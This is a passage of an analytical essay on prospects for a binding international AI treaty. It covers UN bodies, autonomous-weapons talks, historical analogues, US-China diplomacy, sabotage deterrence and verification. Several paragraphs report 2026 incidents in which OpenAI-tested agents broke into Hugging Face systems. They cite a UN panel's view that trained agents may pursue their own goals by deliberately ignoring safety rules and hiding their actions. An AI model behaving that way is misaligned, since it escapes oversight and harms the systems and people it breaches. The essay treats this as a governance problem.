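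Even in force, this treaty would have a limited scope. Article 3 excludes national defense and lets parties exempt activities related to protecting their national security (Council of Europe, 2024). It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of what worries people about advanced AI happens in military programs or in laboratories before release.

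The UN General Assembly established an advisory body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025, and its forty experts first met on 3 March 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes an argument over the panel's independence. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in its work, richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, and the Assembly settled for a vague resolution. The panel reports every year, whereas the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete each cycle of reports. But the AI panel's reports cannot cover military uses and must be "non-prescriptive", so it can warn governments about a danger but cannot tell them how to respond.

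Talks on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human control, have gone on much longer. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons, began discussing them in 2014. On 21 November 2026 they agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not decide whether it would be binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

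The conference chair, Julien Thöni, described this decision as an agreement to start drafting an international instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Max Tegmark, an AI researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had merely agreed to talk for a fourteenth year. Both descriptions are accurate, since governments have agreed to produce a text but not to be bound by it. Countries that want binding rules could leave the consensus forum, as others did in the 1990s to negotiate a ban on landmines, but the main military powers probably would not join the resulting treaty.

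### The alarms of 2026

Two events in 2026 gave governments new reasons to worry about AI. In April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) reports that the Trump administration responded by setting up voluntary reviews of AI models before their release. It also reports that when Anthropic then released a scaled-back version of Mythos called Fable 5, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model, which at the time forced the company to disable both. Chesterman adds that the tests used in the voluntary reviews are classified.

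The other alarm came from OpenAI, which was testing AI agents, or software that carries out tasks on its own. Between May and July, these agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online AI platform, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). OpenAI also notified the UN's trade agency, UNCTAD, of activity that had targeted its system more than 16,000 times. UNCTAD called for mandatory reporting, according to Arete News' *OpenAI 'rogue AI' incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026).

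On 21 September, as world leaders were gathering in New York, the UN panel published its first special brief, which was about the Hugging Face breach. AI became a central topic of the General Assembly's debate, and the Security Council held a meeting on AI and international security, according to People's Daily's *AI“越界”？* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic themselves called for greater oversight, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. In *Out of Bounds*, Mehta (2026) blames both the laboratories' security practices and the structures that regulate AI.

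By early December, neither event had led to a new international obligation. The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons came afterward, but those talks were already scheduled and concerned a different problem. The two events are weak evidence about what larger shocks would do, because neither is known to have killed anyone and only a few months have passed. But they show that an alarm can hold the attention of the UN's most prominent bodies without changing what governments are willing to sign.

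### What smaller disasters have led to

Disasters and discoveries far smaller than a world war have sometimes led to binding agreements, but not reliably. People who expect an AI "warning shot" to change policy often cite Chernobyl or the ozone hole. Adding a few less successful cases gives a more mixed picture:

| Event | Harm across borders? | Agreed cause? | International result |
|---|---|---|---|
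| Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979 | No | Yes | No treaty |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Largely | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl reactor explosion, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Two conventions within five months |
| SARS outbreak, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Revised health regulations, 2005 |
| Fukushima reactor accident, 2011 | Little | Yes | Non-binding action plan |
| COVID-19 pandemic, from 2020 | Yes | No | Pandemic agreement, 2025 |

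Chernobyl got the fastest response. Fallout spread across much of Europe, and the Soviet Union admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. The IAEA already had nuclear experts, lawyers who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union as a member. Without the agency, governments would first have had to agree on who could call a meeting. The IAEA produced no treaty after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, because very little radiation escaped and the United States could fix the problem by changing its own rules.

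The ozone hole also became a crisis at a good time for negotiating a treaty. Scientists had warned in 1974 that certain chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, but industry held off regulation for about ten years. By the time governments were ready to act, the UN's environment program had prepared a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes.

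Five conditions seem to make an agreement more likely:

- an established body that has technical expertise and that rival governments trust to run negotiations
- a clear cause
- direct harm to several countries
- governments whose interests are reasonably well aligned
- a technical or political solution that is ready to use

This list is only a rough guide. The conditions overlap, and the claim that governments agree when their interests align is nearly circular. Most of the cases are already famous in debates about AI or disasters, so they are not a random sample.

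The list also leaves out the world wars, although it fits two outcomes of the 1940s quite well. The UN Charter met all five conditions, if the wartime alliance counts as an established body. The atomic energy talks had a UN commission and addressed an obvious danger, but the victors' interests had diverged and nobody had an inspection system both sides could accept.

COVID-19 is the closest of these cases to a world war in deaths. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, not far below the 20 million threshold for a war-scale catastrophe. Governments responded with an agreement that took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. They left its most contested part, on sharing samples of dangerous germs and the benefits of studying them, for later talks. SARS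 had killed fewer than 1,000 people, yet within about two years it led to stronger binding rules on reporting outbreaks. One catastrophe can kill thousands of times more people than another without producing a stronger treaty.

The treaties that followed quickly were also fairly undemanding. After Chernobyl, states promised to warn one another about nuclear accidents and to help when asked. The duty to warn does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though governments may choose to report them. A similar treaty on AI might require governments to report serious incidents, which is close to what UNCTAD wanted. A modest disaster might be enough to produce such a treaty, but moving from there to limits on the most advanced systems would be much harder.

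### How an AI catastrophe would differ from a war

American officials began planning the UN Charter in the autumn of 1939 and finished the text almost six years later, while the war kept every government's attention on the subject. An AI disaster could be over in hours or days. Leaders would then have to rely on whatever drafts and institutions already existed, and no AI institution is yet comparable to the IAEA of 1986. AI could also cause harm gradually, as the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer did. That would give governments more time, but probably less sense of urgency.

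The Second World War also created a coalition, whose members agreed on most of the UN Charter while they still needed one another to win. An AI accident would not automatically give governments a common enemy or a reason to depend on one another. It would also leave no defeated states on which others could impose terms, as the Allies did on Germany in 1919. A country that suffered less damage than others might see little reason to accept the same limits.

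A deliberate attack would be more like a war. In Mind Matters' *What Can We Learn from History About Stopping AI Warfare?* (2020), Bradley Alaniz and Jed Macosko imagine a government turning AI-enabled devices against the countries that bought them. They expect this to unite the world against the attacker, as Germany's invasion of Poland and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor did. The attack could create a common enemy and a coalition if other governments could show who was responsible.

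The cause of an AI failure may be harder to establish. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave two explanations for the Hugging Face breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The simpler one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that the way companies now train agents can give the agents their own goals, which they may pursue by deliberately ignoring safety rules and hiding what they do. Both could be true, but they point to different treaties. Governments could agree on standards for laboratories if poor security was the main problem, but they might have to restrict which systems anyone may build if the problem was training.

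After a disaster that killed people, governments and companies would have much stronger reasons to prefer the explanation least damaging to them. Some would probably suspect sabotage. The dispute over whether COVID-19 came from animals or a laboratory made cooperation between the United States and China harder, even though scientists had a virus to study. Chesterman proposes rules that would make every AI system traceable to a person, company or state. Such rules could help settle a dispute over what caused an AI disaster, but only if governments adopted them beforehand.

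A catastrophe could also be too large to produce a useful treaty. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people but left the main Allied governments able to negotiate, and the United States stronger than before. An AI catastrophe might not leave any government in that position. The UN panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. If governments lost control of a powerful system, a treaty to restrain it would be of little use because they could no longer keep that promise. A catastrophe would have to be frightening enough to convince the leading powers to agree to a treaty, but small enough for them to recover from. Nobody can choose how severe a catastrophe will be, or knows whether one could meet both conditions.

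A shock could also make governments race harder. Hiroshima alarmed people everywhere, and Stalin responded by ordering a crash program to build his own bomb. The American response to Mythos was somewhat similar, since the export controls kept a dangerous capability from foreigners instead of limiting it for everyone. The lesson governments draw about AI from an event may matter as much as the damage it does. Other governments will want AI for themselves if they learn that it gives its owner great power, but they have more reason to accept limits if they learn that the owner cannot control it.

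### Whether only a huge shock would be enough

Chesterman gives the best case for expecting a major shock to come before an AI treaty, although he does not claim it must be as large as a war. His case includes a comparison with climate change and the power of private companies. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, states committed themselves to making their technology laws comply with international law, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. Chesterman also observes that in the talks on autonomous weapons, states better able to deploy them have tended to be less willing to accept even voluntary limits. If the same is true of advanced AI generally, the leading states will become harder to persuade as their systems improve, and it may take an enormous shock to reverse that.

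Hinton fears that governments will wait for a catastrophe before acting. In 2020, Alaniz and Macosko thought one might well come before proper regulation, but they still hoped a ban would come first. They argued that governments mostly honor bans on weapons of mass destruction, so experts should start by agreeing that malicious AI belongs in that category. The history of those bans is less encouraging than they suggest, because the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ-weapons program after joining the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

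The record since 2023 partly supports Chesterman. Governments have held summits, received scientific warnings and faced at least two real alarms, yet none of this has produced a binding limit on the most advanced systems. This shows only that events so far have not been enough. The gas attacks that helped lead to the Chemical Weapons Convention killed thousands, so the necessary shock could be far smaller than a world war. Even a huge shock might not lead to a treaty, since the 1946 atomic talks failed soon after the deadliest war in history.

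Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, makes the best case against waiting for a catastrophe. He wants an international ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, and thinks governments could agree to one and enforce it now. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Large data centers use as much power as small cities and show up in satellite images. Countries in the agreement could use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone outside it who tried to build superintelligence.

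He also thinks that delay could make a treaty impossible. Better algorithms and more efficient chips may eventually let a small group build superintelligence with equipment that nobody could monitor. Most of the weapons that governments have banned differ in this respect. A treaty on gas, for example, was still feasible decades after Ypres, and inspectors became better at checking chemical plants over time. If Miotti is right about AI, a catastrophe in ten years might create the political will for a ban after governments had lost the means to enforce it.

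Miotti is less convincing about the politics. He cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their bombs, whereas his ban would stop even the leading countries from building the technology their companies are pursuing. His evidence of support includes a 2025 appeal that attracted former officials as different as Susan Rice and Steve Bannon, and more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada. The coalition is broad but does not include the governments that would have to give something up. Miotti concedes that Washington has very little appetite for international cooperation and that rivalry with China is tense.

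He argues that no country has an interest in anyone building a system that could overpower every government, including its own. Leaders who believed this would not need a catastrophe to act, and the disagreement with Chesterman is largely about what could convince them. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. A small failure could help convince leaders if investigators could trace it and it showed a major power losing control of its own system. Such a failure might well do more for a treaty than a disaster that killed millions and left governments arguing about who was to blame.

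## Who could lead a binding order for AI

The states that led the drafting of the UN Charter were winning a war together, still needed one another, and commanded the armies that the new rules covered. Nobody has all these advantages in AI. The possible substitutes are a coalition that wins the AI race, a bargain between the United States and China, a balance of threats, and a treaty made by everyone else.

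### A coalition that wins a lead and offers terms

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed something close to a victor-led order in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under what he called an "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, an offer Amodei compared to Eisenhower's program for peaceful atomic energy. As more countries joined, the remaining rivals would eventually do better by accepting the same offer than by competing.

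This resembles Ikenberry's bargain without the war, except that Amodei hoped the lead might last. Ikenberry's victor accepts limits because it expects to decline. Suppose instead that an AI leader would get 45 of 80 units now without rules and 75 of 80 later, for a total of 120. Rules would again raise the amount to be shared to 100 in each period. An equal split would give the leader only 100 in total, so it would refuse. It might accept 55 now and 75 later, which would also leave the others better off. But if nobody can enforce the rules in the second period, the leader will break any deal that gives it less than 75 then, so the rules would mostly formalize its dominance.

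Amodei has since emphasized caution more. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, he argued that export controls could decide whether China matched the United States in AI, and that a temporary lead might become permanent because AI can help build better AI. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a few years' margin, some of which they could use to build AI more carefully. He also warned that democratic governments and AI companies might abuse the technology. His plan still depends on the leader choosing to use some of its margin to build AI more carefully.

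In reply to the 2024 essay, Max Tegmark argued that nobody would win such a race, because developers are closer to building these systems than to knowing how to control them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that rivals would wait to be offered terms. They expect that China would act before an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence succeeded. Satellites could easily find such a project, and missiles could destroy it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI could help a country locate its enemy's missiles and submarines, and that a government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a reason to attack while it still had one. This danger is a serious problem for a strategy that relies on military superiority.

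The leading states might find it easier to bind themselves before anyone knows who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins. A government may prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything. The two are equal on average, so it would prefer the guarantee only if it valued the first few percent more than the last few.

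For example, suppose a government values any share at the square root of its percentage. A guaranteed 20 percent is then worth about 4.5, and a 20 percent chance of 100 percent is worth only 2. But a government that puts its chance of winning at 80 percent would want a guarantee of at least 64 percent. If two governments were both that confident, they would want at least 128 percent between them and could not agree. Even if they did agree, as the paper concedes, the winner would have no incentive to share once it had superintelligence. The promise would need enforcement that the winner could not switch off.

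### What the United States and China would give up

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, wants the United States and China to stop the race instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the two countries lead a coalition to restrict large-scale training and dangerous research until AI development can proceed safely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

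*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a more detailed text that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, well below what developers used for the leading models of 2023. Governments would report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ beforehand to a new agency, which could refuse or pause them. The writers call these numbers guesses and say they are not well versed in international law.

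Within 120 days, governments would also have to move any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At their full rated speed, they would take about two years to reach the banned level, so someone with a slightly smaller, unmonitored group could not easily build a forbidden model in secret. But they would pass the reporting threshold in about a week, so smaller violations would be much harder to catch.

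Better methods could make small training runs dangerous, so the draft also restricts research on more capable or efficient AI and on better AI chips. Inspectors could interview former AI researchers and monitor their jobs and whereabouts. Few arms treaties have intruded this deeply into the lives of individual scientists.

The new agency's executive council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but none would have a veto. With eight votes, the council could send inspectors to a suspected site in the United States or China within 24 hours, although the inspected country would have a say in choosing the inspectors. Baruch's attempt to remove the veto over punishment helped turn the Soviet Union against his plan in 1946.

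The draft treaty would let parties sabotage or bomb AI facilities as a last resort, even in countries that had not joined. It justifies this as self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 requires an armed attack, and training a model is hard to describe as one. The draft would also be enforced against states that never consented to it, although treaties normally bind only the states that consent to them.

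The United States would give up its lead in advanced models, and its companies would lose much of the business that investors are paying for. China would give up its chance to catch up, including by designing better chips. In return, the agency would normally approve sales of AI chips between members, including chips that American export controls now deny to China, but it would not presume approval for sales of chipmaking machines. Beijing might therefore see the treaty much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan, as a way to make an American advantage permanent.

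A weaker country could also force a deal on a stronger one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a hypothetical scenario in which an American company, working with its government, builds a system able to do almost all remote work. China threatens war unless American development slows down. To avoid war, the two countries make a mostly one-sided agreement under which China monitors the United States and might receive the previous generation of models. The scenario gives a growing leader a reason to accept limits that is missing from the two-period example, because the other side can threaten to make continuing the race far worse for the leader.

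### Talks and export controls in late 2026

Real negotiations are much more modest. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue." According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the two governments may not have been discussing the kind of system that MIRI wants to ban. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

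At Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said afterward that both leaders favored at least minimal safeguards but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement Bessent described could become the basis for a treaty, but so far it is one official's account of a conversation.

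In September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The country that is behind usually has less to lose from a slowdown, so Xi's position may be partly tactical. He may also be worried about losing control of AI. We cannot tell from public statements how much each reason matters.

Export controls are the main American advantage in these talks, and Washington is still tightening them. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it announced further limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on the day of the meeting requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the chip dispute remained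 unresolved. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that progress was easier on farm trade, which might build trust. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027.

The atomic talks of 1946 stalled partly because neither side would give up its main advantage first. Chips could produce the same deadlock, but they are easier to trade in stages. Washington could allow more sales to Chinese data centers that admitted inspectors, and stop the sales if China expelled the inspectors. The offer will be worth less if China learns to make comparable chips, so the United States may have more to gain by bargaining soon.

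### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on threats first and agreements second. A country that raced to build superintelligence might lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Either way, rival powers would have a reason to sabotage the project, and knowing this should deter the country from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

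A government could start by spying on an AI project and secretly corrupting its training. If that failed, it could use malware to attack the data center's power or cooling systems, and finally fire missiles at the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think hiding a large data center underground would be impractical because it would take three to five times as long to build, cost several hundred billion dollars, and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

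They consider this more realistic than a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid and nobody has a reliable way to check compliance. They also say that deterrence needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, but keeping it stable would take much arms control. They recommend understandings not to fortify data centers, modeled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses, and inspections to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. AI inspectors might one day examine secret code and report only whether it complied. The threat of sabotage would give governments leverage to demand such inspections.

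*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that deterrence through the threat of sabotage could become the default if sabotage is easy enough. It suggests that countries could make deterrence safer by reducing their AI capabilities and infrastructure, so that a violator would need longer to build a dangerous system. But governments able to agree on such cuts would already be close to agreeing on a treaty.

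*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. Suppose a first strike costs *I* to launch and has a probability π of destroying the enemy's weapons. If it fails, the enemy retaliates and causes damage *D*. Striking is worthwhile only if the gain from success is more than

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

Suppose an attacker loses 10 by striking and another 1,000 if the strike fails. With an even chance of success, the gain from a successful strike must exceed 1,020 to make it worthwhile. With a one-in-ten chance, it must exceed 9,100. Submarines that can survive an attack keep the chance of success low, so waiting is safe. According to the paper, an AI race offers no such protection, because the first state to build a general AI that it can control would dominate the others completely, leaving them unable to strike back.

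Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that their plan relies on sabotage before the race is over, not on retaliation afterward, so it depends on governments noticing a dangerous project in time. Satellites can find a huge data center, but they cannot show that researchers inside have discovered a much better training method. A government that learned of the discovery late might have to choose between attacking on poor evidence and accepting defeat.

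Secret sabotage can also be hard to distinguish from an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong anyway, which gives attackers cover. But a government that mistook sabotage for a software bug would not be deterred, and a government might retaliate after an ordinary bug that it took for an attack. Deterrence could delay superintelligence while two powers negotiated, but it would not create rules for anyone else, and a mistake could start the war that deterrence was meant to prevent.

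### A treaty without the leading AI states

Smaller states have made important treaties, including the Rome Statute, over the objections of great powers, and they could do the same for AI. Members of such a treaty could set safety rules for AI products sold in their countries, limit what their own police and armies do with AI, require companies to report accidents, and prosecute people who cause harm on their territory. If enough rich countries joined, companies might prefer to follow one set of rules everywhere, but they might instead withhold their best products from members.

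The treaty's members could not send inspectors into a laboratory in California or Beijing, limit the training of models there, or control how the American and Chinese armed forces use them. They would have the least influence over models that companies build but never sell abroad, which may include the most dangerous ones.

A few middle powers have more leverage because they are part of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines, and South Korea produces much of the specialized memory that AI chips use. Together with Japan and Taiwan, these countries could in principle sell only to companies and countries that accepted monitoring, which would affect even the United States. But all of them rely on American military support to some extent, so they are unlikely to try this if the United States objects.

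The UN would give a treaty wider support but little extra control over AI. Chesterman cites a UN finding that only seven countries, all wealthy, had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none. In *Silicon Sovereigns* he writes that many people in developing countries worry more about missing out on AI than about its misuse. A treaty that reflected their priorities might do more to spread AI than to limit it.

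The best reason for these states to act first is to prepare for a later agreement. They could train inspectors, test methods of monitoring chips and write a usable treaty text. They could also stop companies from moving dangerous projects to countries with weaker rules. If the United States and China changed their minds after an accident, they could build on this work.

### Powers that companies hold

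In 1945 the governments that signed the UN Charter controlled the forces it was meant to restrain, and the American government owned the atomic bomb. In AI, private companies hold much of the control that states held then. Chesterman argues that a handful of people at a few firms control the most important parts of the industry, including computing power, cloud services and the development and release of models. Governments can make promises to one another, but the companies often have the knowledge and equipment needed to keep those promises.

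AI research has also shifted toward companies. By 2022, they had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked, according to *Silicon Sovereigns*. In 2021 the U.S. government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defense, and Google spent as much on its subsidiary DeepMind alone. Chesterman compares the largest firms to the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of world trade and had its own army. He accepts that today's companies lack that economic and military power, but thinks their cultural and political influence may be greater.

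The comparison also supports a different conclusion, because the British government took over the East India Company's powers in India in 1858. States can still restrain today's companies if they are willing to accept economic losses. Between 2020 and 2023, China's crackdown on its technology industry reduced the companies' market value by trillions of dollars and ended with Alibaba splitting into six units. American export controls determine which foreign customers can buy advanced chips, and in 2026 they forced Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily. The European Union places extra duties on the largest platforms. The American government has had less success with competition law, losing cases against Microsoft and Meta.

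How a state uses its power also changes with the people in office. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on some advanced AI models as well as on chips. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to withdraw it, but kept and adapted the controls on chips. Other governments would hesitate to rely on an American promise that the next president could drop so easily, even if the companies were obeying the law.

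Companies sometimes want more limits on AI than governments do. In early 2026 Anthropic clashed publicly with the U.S. Department of Defense after Amodei asked that its Claude model not be used for lethal decisions or mass surveillance of Americans. But Chesterman observes that technology companies tend to accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals, and much of the economy now depends on their success. Their power is a bigger obstacle to signing a treaty than to enforcing one, because a determined government can reach their buildings, chips, electricity and staff.

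### What a leader would have to check and enforce

The postwar pattern applies best to rules that the leading states would impose on others. The United States and China could agree to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and smaller states, much as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues expect even rivals to agree on this. The two governments would mainly have to track chip exports and stop thieves from copying powerful models, and could continue their own research.

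Limits on the leaders themselves are a different matter. In 1945 the great powers protected themselves with the veto, and the Charter still had some value because it applied to everyone else. A ban on superintelligence that exempted the United States and China would miss the countries most likely to build it. Each would have to let the other check several things:

| What to check | Possible methods | Main difficulty |
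|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Tracking from factory to data center, public or shared registers | Finding chips that companies have already sold or smuggled |
| What the chips are doing | Inspectors, cameras, power measurements, repeating a sample of declared work | Protecting military and commercial secrets |
| Whether researchers have found more efficient methods | Interviews, auditors inside companies, protection for whistleblowers | Ideas are easy to hide |
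| Whether anyone has copied a finished model | Security audits and access records | A copy can leave no physical trace |

Methods for finding and monitoring chips are the most promising, but a treaty that relied on them alone would weaken as researchers learned to do more with fewer chips.

Enforcement would also have to work against a leader. The other members could refuse to sell chips to most countries that cheated, but this would have much less effect on the United States, which designs most of the best chips, or on a China that could make its own. In practice, only these two powers could stop each other, so each would need enough warning to respond. If a secret project took a year and inspectors usually found such projects within three months, the other side would usually have at least nine months to demand an explanation, impose penalties or restart its own work. If inspectors needed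 eleven months, it would have only one, and neither government would have much reason to trust the treaty.
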